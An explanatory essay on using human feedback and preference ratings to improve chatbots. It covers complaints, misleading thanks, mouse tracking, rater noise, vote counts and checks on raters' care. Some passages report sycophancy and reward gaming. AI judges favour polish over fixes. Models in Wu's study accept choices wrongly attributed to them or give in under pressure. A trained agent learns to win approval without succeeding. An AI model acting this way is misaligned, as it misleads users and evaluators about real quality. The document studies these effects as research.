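Researchers disagree about whether all this work pays off. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu and colleagues took conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer. In one version it saw only the user's original question. In the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these rewrites at a time. GPT-4 graded the results on the short questions of MT-Bench and on WildBench, which has long and detailed requests from real users:

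| Source of conversations, chatbot | MT-Bench, rewrites without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions in three cases out of four and hurt on long questions in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. Alternatively, they suggest, lessons from complaints may help only with easier tasks.

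Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints are useful but that the tests fail to show it. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without access to the complaint. An AI judge that was given the complaint then decided whether each revision resolved it. Access to the complaint raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

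They then asked an AI judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. For the larger model, the judge chose the revision made without the complaint 55% of the time and the one made with it 33% of the time (the rest were ties). Among 215 cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had resolved it, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. Revisions made without a complaint tend to improve tone and layout, and these improvements apparently influenced the judge more than the mistake did.

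The reliability of this result depends on the judge that decided whether a complaint had been resolved. When a person checked 63 of its verdicts on real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24. The two could still have agreed often if most verdicts were the same. If each called 80% of the revisions "resolved", chance agreement would be 68%, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed 76% of the time. Even then, they would disagree on about one case in four, which is more than the 19-point gap measured for the larger model.

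Random errors by the judge would make that gap look smaller than it is. An error that favours one side could make it look larger, and a likely one is that the judge passes revisions that were written in response to a complaint and mention the right words without fixing anything. Suppose revisions really resolve 60% of complaints, whether or not they were written with the complaint in view. If the judge also passes a quarter of the failed revisions written without the complaint, it will report 70% for that group. To report 89% for the revisions written with it, the judge would have to pass 72% of the failures, almost three times the rate for the other group. A bias that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily explain part of the gap.

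The evidence is firmer for errors that the researchers planted, where the human check gave a kappa of 0.81. The larger model fixed 86.3% of these errors unaided and 95.6% when told how to fix them. A simulated user who said only that the answer was wrong improved the results slightly, by about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. Among 205 cases where only the informed revision had fixed the planted error, the AI judge preferred the revision that was still wrong 39% of the time. It's reasonable to accept that complaints help to repair answers and that AI judges often miss the repair, but the exact figures for real conversations are rough.

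That doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' findings, because the two teams tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repaired the answer the user had complained about and trained no model. Liu and colleagues trained models on complaints, including those that were a matter of taste, and tested them on other people's questions. A complaint about one recipe may be very useful for fixing that recipe but of little use for writing another. A judge that missed improvements can't easily explain the training results either, since it would have had to undervalue the complaint-trained models on long questions but not on short ones.

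Liu and colleagues' comparison of the rewritten answers partly supports both sides. A reward model preferred the rewrite made with the complaint 19% of the time when it saw only the original question, and 48% of the time when it also saw the complaint. Hiding the complaint therefore made those rewrites look much worse than they were, but even with it in view they were no better than fresh answers from the same model.

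No one has yet trained a model only on complaints that hold for everyone and had people who know the right answers judge it on new questions. Until someone does, the safest use of complaints is to find faults and turn them into test questions, keeping each complaint with its question so that whoever marks the next model's answer knows what to look for.

### Thanks for a job not done

Complaints at least show that the user noticed a problem. Kongsilp used simulated users to study what happens when a model learns from people who are polite about failures or unaware of them. A small language model did 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp repeated this in 127 runs, some as long as a simulated year. In most runs, the model had to buy products in an imitation online shop. Kongsilp tried several judges, including the true outcome,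 the model's own assessment of its work, and a second small model that read only the request and the customer's reaction.

When the second model was the judge and the customers reacted as real people might, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In those three, the judge had counted between one and three polite farewells as successes. One customer wanted loafers, got nothing, and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model learned from these farewells that buying nothing was the right thing to do, and its test score fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100.

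Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict is good. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Its instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers farewell, so this wasn't an independent test. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of a model that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. The judge was accepting only about two attempts a day by then, but Kongsilp couldn't establish whether this caused the decline.

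Reading users' reactions carefully doesn't help if they can't see the result. In another experiment, the model worked as a customer service agent and had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer never saw. The judge accepted 444 conversations as successful, but the agent had failed in 355 of them (80%). The judge hadn't misread the customers' reactions. One customer, for example, asked the agent to cancel all their flights, wrongly believed that it had, and thanked it sincerely.

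Users' thanks were a useful sign of success in retail conversations but misleading in airline bookings. Before any training, the judge detected approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline bookings, it detected approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. This may be because the correct response to some airline requests was to refuse them, and users seldom respond to a refusal with warm thanks.

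The larger of two models trained on these reactions scored 4% on test tasks, down from 23%. The score of a same-sized model trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%, and with three runs each, the gap between the two could be due to chance. The clear difference was on airline tasks, where the model trained on reactions ended at 2% and the other at 35%. Real customers may also be less courteous than an AI playing one, so the 80% figure may not hold exactly elsewhere.

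The problem doesn't depend on simulation, though. Someone who thanks a chatbot for ordering carbonara ingredients hasn't yet seen the groceries. A developer should count thanks as success only where the user could have checked the result. In other cases, the developer can often check directly, for example by looking up whether a flight the user asked to cancel is still booked. Kongsilp also proposes waiting for later actions, such as a return or a second request to cancel, because "Actions carry no courtesy". That idea is untested, and like any later measure, it delays the feedback.

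### Mouse movements and gaze

Some traces appear before the user has done anything deliberate. Chang and colleagues recorded where 59 paid workers moved their mouse and, through their webcams, roughly where they looked, ten times a second, as they read AI answers on topics they had chosen. In 695 comparisons the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then tested how well software could predict that choice:

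| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| All mouse, gaze and length measurements | 61% |
| The 50 most useful measurements | 64% |
| The same without gaze | 63% |
| The same without the mouse | 61% |

The 64% figure is probably a little too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on, so some may have looked useful only by chance. The 61% from all measurements doesn't have this problem, and it's still better than the 55% from text.

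The most useful clues were how long people spent on an answer and how far down they read, since they tended to finish the answers they liked. Mouse movements were more informative than gaze, mainly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. For short answers, which need no scrolling, gaze was more informative. Some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back and some barely read at all, so ten seconds on an answer could mean interest in one person and confusion in another. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, a requirement that users at home don't have.

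Chang and colleagues then trained eight small models on the predicted preferences and had an AI judge rate their answers on a ten-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.35 points when the predictions came from mouse data without gaze, 0.19 when gaze was added, and 0.12 when the predictions came from text alone. Training on the workers' stated choices raised ratings by only 0.11. This is probably because training on the predictions gave more weight to confident ones, while the stated choices came with no measure of confidence, rather than because mouse data reveals preferences better than stated choices do.

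The case for webcams is so far weak even before considering privacy. Mouse data offers a modest improvement, but collecting it reduces privacy in a way that users can't easily see. People know when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or type a complaint, but few would expect a chatbot to record which paragraph about a medical symptom they lingered over. The workers in this study had consented, and the researchers stored no video, but the researchers warn that their results may encourage companies to track people without their consent. A developer who wants some of the benefit could ask permission and keep only one number per answer, such as how far down the user scrolled.

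## Measuring noise and deciding how many judgements are enough

In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), researchers had people rate the same film trailers five times and used each round of ratings to test three systems that predict what people will like. The same system could come out best or worst depending on the round. To find out how much of a result is noise, a developer has to collect some of the judgements more than once from the same people.

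### Splitting the variation into its sources

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, describe a film rating as the sum of four parts, which apply equally well to a chatbot's carbonara recipe:

rating = general quality + rater's generosity + personal match + noise of the occasion

A person's rating of a recipe can be divided into four parts. General quality is the part that everyone's ratings share. Generosity is how high the rater tends to score anything. Personal match is how well the recipe suits the rater, who may, for example, hate eggs. Occasion noise covers mood, attention and the difficulty of turning an opinion into a number.

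A developer can separate these parts by building repeats into the collection:

1. Show each rater some answers a second time after a few days, without pointing them out. For pairwise choices, swap left and right.
2. Give some answers to several raters, ideally the same set to all of them.
3. Repeat a few answers after a month or two. If people change more verdicts over the longer gap, their tastes or standards have probably moved.

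The difference between two ratings contains the noise of both, so half the average squared difference is the variance that one rating contributes. With invented figures for a five-point scale:

| Source | How to estimate it | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the occasion | Same rater, same answer, twice: average squared difference of 0.50, halved | 0.25 |
| Generosity | Variance of raters' averages on the same large set of answers | 0.20 |
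| Personal match | Two raters, same answer: average squared difference of 2.00, halved, minus the two figures above | 0.55 |
| General quality | Total variance of 1.60, minus the three figures above | 0.60 |

Two ratings of an answer by the same person share everything except the noise, so their correlation is 1.35 / 1.60 = 0.84. Ratings by two different people share only general quality, so their correlation is 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.38. These raters are each consistent but don't agree much with each other, so hiring more careful ones would barely help.

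A check of annotators' consistency can be small. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again much later in reverse order. They repeated their exact score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers, which received the top score in 46 of 48 judgements. This suggests that the annotators were paying attention, even though they changed a third of their overall scores when they saw a pair again.

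### How often people repeat themselves

On the film website MovieLens, 615 members re-rated films they had rated typically about three years earlier. Chen and colleagues found that only 49% of the 1,444 repeat ratings exactly matched the originals on the half-star scale. But the correlation between old and new ratings was 0.86, and a member's films stayed in the same order 86% of the time. Most changes were therefore too small to affect which films people preferred. Some must also reflect real changes in taste, given how much time had passed.

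Chatbot answers will usually give a lower correlation, because they differ less in quality than films do. Suppose the total variance of the film ratings is 1, of which 0.86 is stable and 0.14 is noise. If the stable variance were a quarter as large and the noise stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.215 / 0.355 = 0.61, even though people rated just as carefully.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few papers to test directly whether people repeat their pairwise choices between AI answers. Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% for choices they had originally marked "much better" and 58.6% for those marked "slightly better". With so few repeats, the gap between those two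 rates could be due to chance, and the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Some ratings are inconsistent because there is nothing to judge, and others because the answer can be read in different ways. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind. Of 44 repeats that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 as having nothing to judge and 14 as open to different readings. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is. A developer can leave greetings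 out of the test set and tell raters whether to reward neutrality.

### What random errors cost

Suppose a share *p* of people truly prefer version A, and a share *e* of all votes are accidentally flipped to the other side. A keeps the unflipped votes of its supporters and gains the flipped votes of its opponents:

observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

If 20% of judgements are flipped, a true win rate of 55% looks like 53%. A rater who clicks at random on 40% of the pairs produces this flip rate, since half of the random clicks land on the wrong answer.

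The smaller lead takes more votes to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real), the number needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (observed win rate − 0.5)²

If each vote has a probability *e* of being flipped, flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2e and the number of votes needed by 1 / (1 − 2e)². We can estimate *e* from the retest. A person gives the same verdict twice if neither vote is flipped or both are, so the share of matching repeats, *A*, is (1 − e)² + e². This rearranges to (1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1, so the number of votes needed is multiplied by 1 / (2A − 1).

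| Votes flipped | Matching repeats | A true 55% looks like | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 55% | 784 |
| 10% | 82% | 54% | 1,225 |
| 20% | 68% | 53% | 2,178 |
| 30% | 58% | 52% | 4,900 |
| 40% | 52% | 51% | 19,600 |

The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a flip rate of 20%, or perhaps slightly less, because people who switched to a tie also counted as having changed their minds. But 75 repeats are too few for planning, because with that margin of error the number of votes needed could be anywhere from about 1,400 to 5,300. If 500 repeats gave the same result, the range would narrow to about 1,800 to 2,800.

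These numbers are also correct only if every vote is independent. If each person casts *m* votes and any two votes from the same person have a correlation of *r*, the total needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 votes per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the 2,178 votes become about 4,250. The increase is smaller if the developer recruits more people and asks each for fewer votes.

### Noise or real disagreement?

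People who disagree may simply want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged the same pairs of AI answers. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair:

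| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and that most reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again. Someone with no firm view on length might choose the longer of two recipes on Monday and the shorter one on Thursday. If a colleague chose the shorter one on Monday, the disagreement would look like a difference in taste, although it was partly noise.

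Repeats can separate the two. Let *B* be the share of pairs on which two people agree and *s* the share on which they would agree if neither made random errors. If both have the same error rate, then

2s − 1 = (2B − 1) / (2A − 1)

Suppose people match their own earlier choices 68% of the time and each other's 60% of the time. Then 2s − 1 = 0.20 / 0.36 = 0.56, so *s* is 78%. Two people choose differently on 40% of pairs, but their preferences differ on only about 22%. If people agreed with each other as often as with themselves, noise alone could explain all the disagreement.

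Raters can disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently, even if they share the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Each will give the same verdicts again, so a retest can't detect the misunderstanding. The developer has to ask a few raters what they thought the question meant, and rewrite it if their answers differ.

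A majority vote hides real disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. One widely used model gave its preferred answer an average 84% chance of winning where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% where most had called a tie. Developers should therefore keep every individual vote, so that they can later train a model to predict the split or offer both kinds of answer.

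### More answers or more raters per answer?

With a fixed budget, a developer can have many answers judged once or fewer answers judged several times. Suppose *R* raters share the work equally and judge *N* answers from one version, with *K* ratings per answer. The variance of the version's average score is roughly

quality / N + (match + noise) / (N × K) + generosity / R

With the variances from the first table and 20 raters, the last term is 0.20 / 20 = 0.01, a typical error of 0.1 of a point. Judging more answers does not reduce this error, but using the same raters for both versions removes it from a comparison. For 1,000 ratings, the other two terms together give a typical error of 0.04 if raters judge 1,000 answers once each, and 0.08 if they judge 100 answers ten times each. Repeat ratings of an answer reduce only the middle term, and ratings of new answers would reduce it just as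 much, because it depends on the total number of ratings.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same two recommendations from data. At Google, they collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from professional translators, with three translators per document. They then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often all the significant differences in one study had the same direction in another. Rankings were most stable when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document, and when the budget was spent on rating more documents rather than rating the same ones again. They caution that the second result depends on whether raters or documents vary more.

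Their data also show how much averaging can increase agreement between raters. Two translators' rankings of the systems on single English–Chinese documents had an agreement of only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Over all the documents they shared, the agreement was 0.85.

Other researchers recommend spending a fixed budget on fewer items, with more ratings of each, instead. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that doing this, with as many as 100 responses per item, can make results more reproducible. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar pattern with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They simulated one model that reproduced people's verdicts and another that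 replaced 30% of them at random. They needed 1,000 ratings, with 100 per conversation, to distinguish the models by how well they matched the spread of opinion. They needed 5,000, with 40 per conversation, to distinguish them by how often they matched the most common verdict. For a set of social media comments, however, one rating per comment was enough for the second measure.

The two groups disagree mostly because they had different aims. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system was better on average, which takes only one rating per answer. Pandita and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could predict what people think of each item, which takes more than one rating per item because a single rating doesn't show whether opinion was split. A developer comparing chatbots should usually follow Riley and colleagues, and one testing an AI judge or a safety filter should consider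 Pandita and colleagues' advice.

Pandita and colleagues also show that an analysis can underestimate how many ratings are needed if it ignores that each person rates many items. In the social media data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell the two models apart by the most common verdict. When the simulation kept each batch of raters together, 2,500 ratings were needed.

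### Why more votes don't cure bias

The flip formula works only if errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 55% of people prefer A, but 20% of their votes go to B by mistake, while only 10% of B's supporters vote for A. A then gets 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 48.5% of the votes and loses. If inattentive people tend to click on the left, a developer can balance the errors by randomising which answer appears there, but this doesn't help if they tend to click on the longer answer.

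When a bias is large enough to reverse the majority preference, collecting more votes makes the wrong result more likely. Suppose only 48% of people would prefer a new version after careful reading, but its longer answers raise its share of the vote to 53%. The worse version then comes out ahead about 73% of the time with 100 votes and 97% of the time with 1,000. With 10,000 votes it is almost certain to win, because the extra votes reduce the noise that sometimes gave the right result by luck.

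Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the result. In a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts an average of 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistent raters err towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit may explain part of the pattern. Before filtering raters this way, a developer should check whether those who remain are more accurate or just harsher.

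### Choices people don't recognise

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether people would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty people recruited through the research website Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For each person, four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected.

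People objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed or at least unreported, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected at all. Wu had AI models sort the written reasons by which answer they described:

| What the person wrote | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Objected that this wasn't their choice | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
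| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% |

One person compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one that linked the name to Venus. When the page showed them the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, they praised it for "specific and accurate information".

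This is good evidence against treating written reasons as proof that raters chose with care, because people can make up a careful-sounding reason to fit what is on the screen. It also means that raters can't be relied on to report a software fault that mixes up the two answers on a confirmation page.

We can infer much less from the result about the original choice. In ordinary data collection, nobody swaps the answers and the developer records the first click. A person may read both recipes properly, choose the better one and forget its wording a moment later, especially if the page then presents the other as their choice. The 34.5% who defended their real choice evidently remembered something about it. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet, although the questionnaire may also have prompted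 the idea. To find out whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again.

Participants in the study agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.12 if chance agreement is 50%. This figure is less prominent in the study but more worrying. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste and errors in the old labels, but it also suggests that many of these pairs were close calls.

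Wu also ran a version of the test on 15 AI models, since developers might use them instead of human raters. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and Wu then referred to the other answer, without comment, as the model's choice. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some apparently caught the swap only by checking their earlier explanation. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu openly urged the models to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but a developer who uses an AI judge should never let it see which answer anyone hopes will win.

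### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairwise choices from a public Anthropic dataset after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Wu measured signal by the margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in unaltered test data. The margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, which is how often the model gave the preferred answer the higher score, fell much more slowly. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

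The flip formula explains most of this difference. Reversed labels, like raters who answer at random, shrink a lead without overturning it. If 90% of people prefer one recipe, reversing 20% of the labels cuts its Bradley–Terry lead from 2.2 to 1.0 but doesn't change accuracy. A halved margin therefore doesn't mean the model has lost half its information. Smaller scores do count for less against the penalty for drifting from the original model, but a developer can correct for this by multiplying them by a constant.

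The experiment also found changes in the order of answers, which rescaling can't repair. Reversing 10% of labels changed which answer the smaller model scored higher in 11% of test pairs. Accuracy hardly changed because newly correct choices offset most of the new mistakes. Two training runs on clean data would probably differ on some pairs as well. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Length is easy to detect even in noisy data, so random label errors can bias the trained model.

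Wu found that errors did the most damage in close calls, where people are also least reliable. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. A rater who is guessing would get about half of them right, so real guessing should do less harm.

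Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit over a random pick shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, as it had to, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The comparison also favoured the model trained on the original labels, because it scored its own picks. Even the model trained on pure noise gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. The top score tends to rise with the number of answers, so a rising reward doesn't show that the answers are improving.

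Errors in the test labels also distort measured accuracy, by the same formula as for votes. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a reward model that picks the preferred answer 80% of the time will score 68%. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's "much better" choices. When asked again, people made the same choice 73.9% of the time, which implies that about 15% of the labels were flipped. A perfect model would therefore score about 85%, and a score of 72.8% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%. This correction rests on only 46 repeated choices, but it would have been impossible without repeats.

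## Paying raters for careful work: checks, bonuses and contracts

Raters can spend minutes reading two long answers properly, or click on one in a second. If they earn the same for both, they have a reason to just click, and the developer sees only the click. Economists call this hidden effort. It is a particular problem with preferences because they often have no right answer. For example, a rater who picks a carbonara recipe with cream may like cream, or may not have read either recipe.

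Liu, Wang and colleagues model noise by assuming that a rater either reads a pair carefully or flips a coin, and the same model works for effort. If a rater's care is the share of pairs they read carefully, the number of votes needed to detect a lead grows by a factor of 1/care². Detecting a lead therefore takes four times as many votes from raters who are careful half the time as from raters who are always careful, so a developer could pay up to four times as much per vote for full care without spending more overall.

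### Gold questions

A gold question is one whose answer the developer already knows. The developer mixes gold questions in with the ordinary ones without telling raters which they are. Raters who guess get about half of the gold questions wrong, so the developer can identify them.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend gold questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. To find them, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and select those with the most certain predictions. They suggest that human experts then remove any unsuitable pairs. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

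They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, who each chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two of the nine were checks. Half of the participants got ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half got the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right. Accuracy on the other seven pairs was as follows:

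| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated the two groups slightly better, but with 45 people per version and seven pairs each, the difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who pass are careful with close calls. The people who failed still gave useful answers. If raters always find the safer answer when they read carefully and guess when they don't, 81.1% accuracy means they read carefully 62% of the time, compared with 84% for those who passed.

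Two gold questions are too few to judge a rater. Someone who guesses every time passes both 25% of the time, and someone who is careful half the time does so 56% of the time. Ten questions are better, but the developer then shouldn't demand a perfect score, because a careful rater who slips on one question in twenty gets all ten right only 60% of the time.

Because gold questions have obvious answers, raters can pass them by skimming. They can also learn to recognise questions that the developer reuses. A developer who selects gold questions using a reward model that favours long answers may end up with questions in which the longer answer is right, and then a rater who always clicks on the longer one will pass. The developer should therefore include some in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Gold questions can also wrongly penalise raters who sincerely disagree with the answer key,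 sometimes because they've noticed a flaw that its author missed.

### Comparison with an expert

Instead of planting questions, a developer can have an expert judge a sample of the rater's ordinary pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the expected agreement is

agreement = (1 + *c* × care) / 2

where *c* measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way. Suppose 80% of careful people prefer recipe A, and the expert also has an 80% chance of choosing it. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, which makes *c* 0.36. A rater who is careful half the time agrees 59% of the time. If opinion on the recipes is evenly split, *c* is zero and agreement is 50% however carefully the rater reads.

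This makes expert checks expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would require inspecting roughly 100 to 500 pairs to assess one rater reliably. The fourth required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater judges 1,000 pairs a week and the developer wants a weekly check, the expert has to redo a large part of the work. The developer could hire the expert to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the expert's work.

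Checking raters against an expert wrongly penalises careful people whose tastes differ from the expert's. Raters can also pass by learning what the expert likes. If pay depends on agreement, even conscientious raters have a reason to do this, and the developer will end up with many ratings that reflect one person's taste.

### Repeating a rater's own items

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking individual raters with repeated pairs, which also measure noise. This needs no expert or answer key, and a rater with unusual but stable tastes passes easily. The same formula applies, except that *c* now depends on how consistent a fully careful rater is. If a fully careful rater makes the same choice 90% of the time, *c* is 0.8, and a rater who is careful half the time matches 70% of their earlier choices.

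Repeating items is a better way to check raters than comparing their answers with an expert's whenever careful raters agree with themselves more often than with the expert. The advantage of repeats should therefore be largest for close calls on which people have firm but different tastes, and smallest where one answer is plainly better.

But people may not be consistent enough for this to work well. Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed in their main payment simulations that fully careful raters would repeat 99% of their choices, although they report a similar pattern for a wider range of values. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If those people were reading carefully, *c* was 0.36, the same as in the expert example, and the only advantage of repeats would be that they cost less.

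A rater can also be consistent without reading. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match every earlier choice, and so will someone who deliberately picks the worse one. Swapping left and right catches people who always click on the same side, but not either of these raters. Raters may also remember what they chose if the repeat comes too soon. The check wrongly penalises people who find two answers equally good or who have changed their minds for a good reason.

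### Time limits and attention checks

A minimum reading time catches people who click through too fast to have read anything. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a published estimate of the shortest possible reading time, 225 milliseconds plus 25 for each character, or about 35 seconds for two answers totalling 1,400 characters. They set their limit at 40% of the estimate (14 seconds in this example) to allow for people who skim or decide partway through. They warned participants who went faster, and dropped anyone who did so on five or more pairs.

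The attention checks were ordinary-looking texts with an instruction in the middle to click the left button. Of 400 participants, 158 failed these checks, 18 more were too fast, and 11 had completed too few pairs. The researchers paid an average of $15 an hour but still excluded 46.8% of participants, a rate they describe as in line with earlier studies.

Both checks are easy to beat. A rater can wait out a minimum time while doing something else, and can search the text for odd instructions without thinking about which answer is better. The checks also penalise some raters unfairly, including fast readers, those who rightly stop at an obvious error, and those who see the planted sentence as a fault in the answer and mark the answer down for it.

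Even a crude check can change which raters look cheapest. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and AI models interpret the word "they", discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, mainly for inattention. The researchers had to pay them anyway, so the price of 100 usable answers rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 answers and were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. There were too few students to establish that the difference in accuracy was real, but their lower price would have been reason enough to choose them.

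### How many items to check

How many checks a developer needs depends on how far apart careful and less careful raters score. If a careful rater passes each check with probability *p* and a less careful one with probability *q*, the number needed for a 5% chance of misjudging either person is approximately

n = 1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

For repeats in the example above, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, so n = 2.71 × (0.30 + 0.46)² / 0.2², or about 40. The table compares the three checks, assuming that a fully careful rater gets 95% of gold questions right:

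| Check | Fully careful rater passes | Half-careful rater passes | Checks needed to tell them apart | Checks needed if the second rater is 80% careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 95% | 72.5% | 25 | 110 |
| Repeats | 90% | 70% | 40 | 200 |
| Expert's verdict | 68% | 59% | 310 | 1,900 |

The last figure is higher than the 100 to 500 from Liu, Wang and colleagues because their calculation assumes the best possible test, while this one uses only whether the rater and the expert agree. If careful raters made the same choice only 68% of the time when asked again, testing raters with repeated questions would take as many checks as comparing them with the expert.

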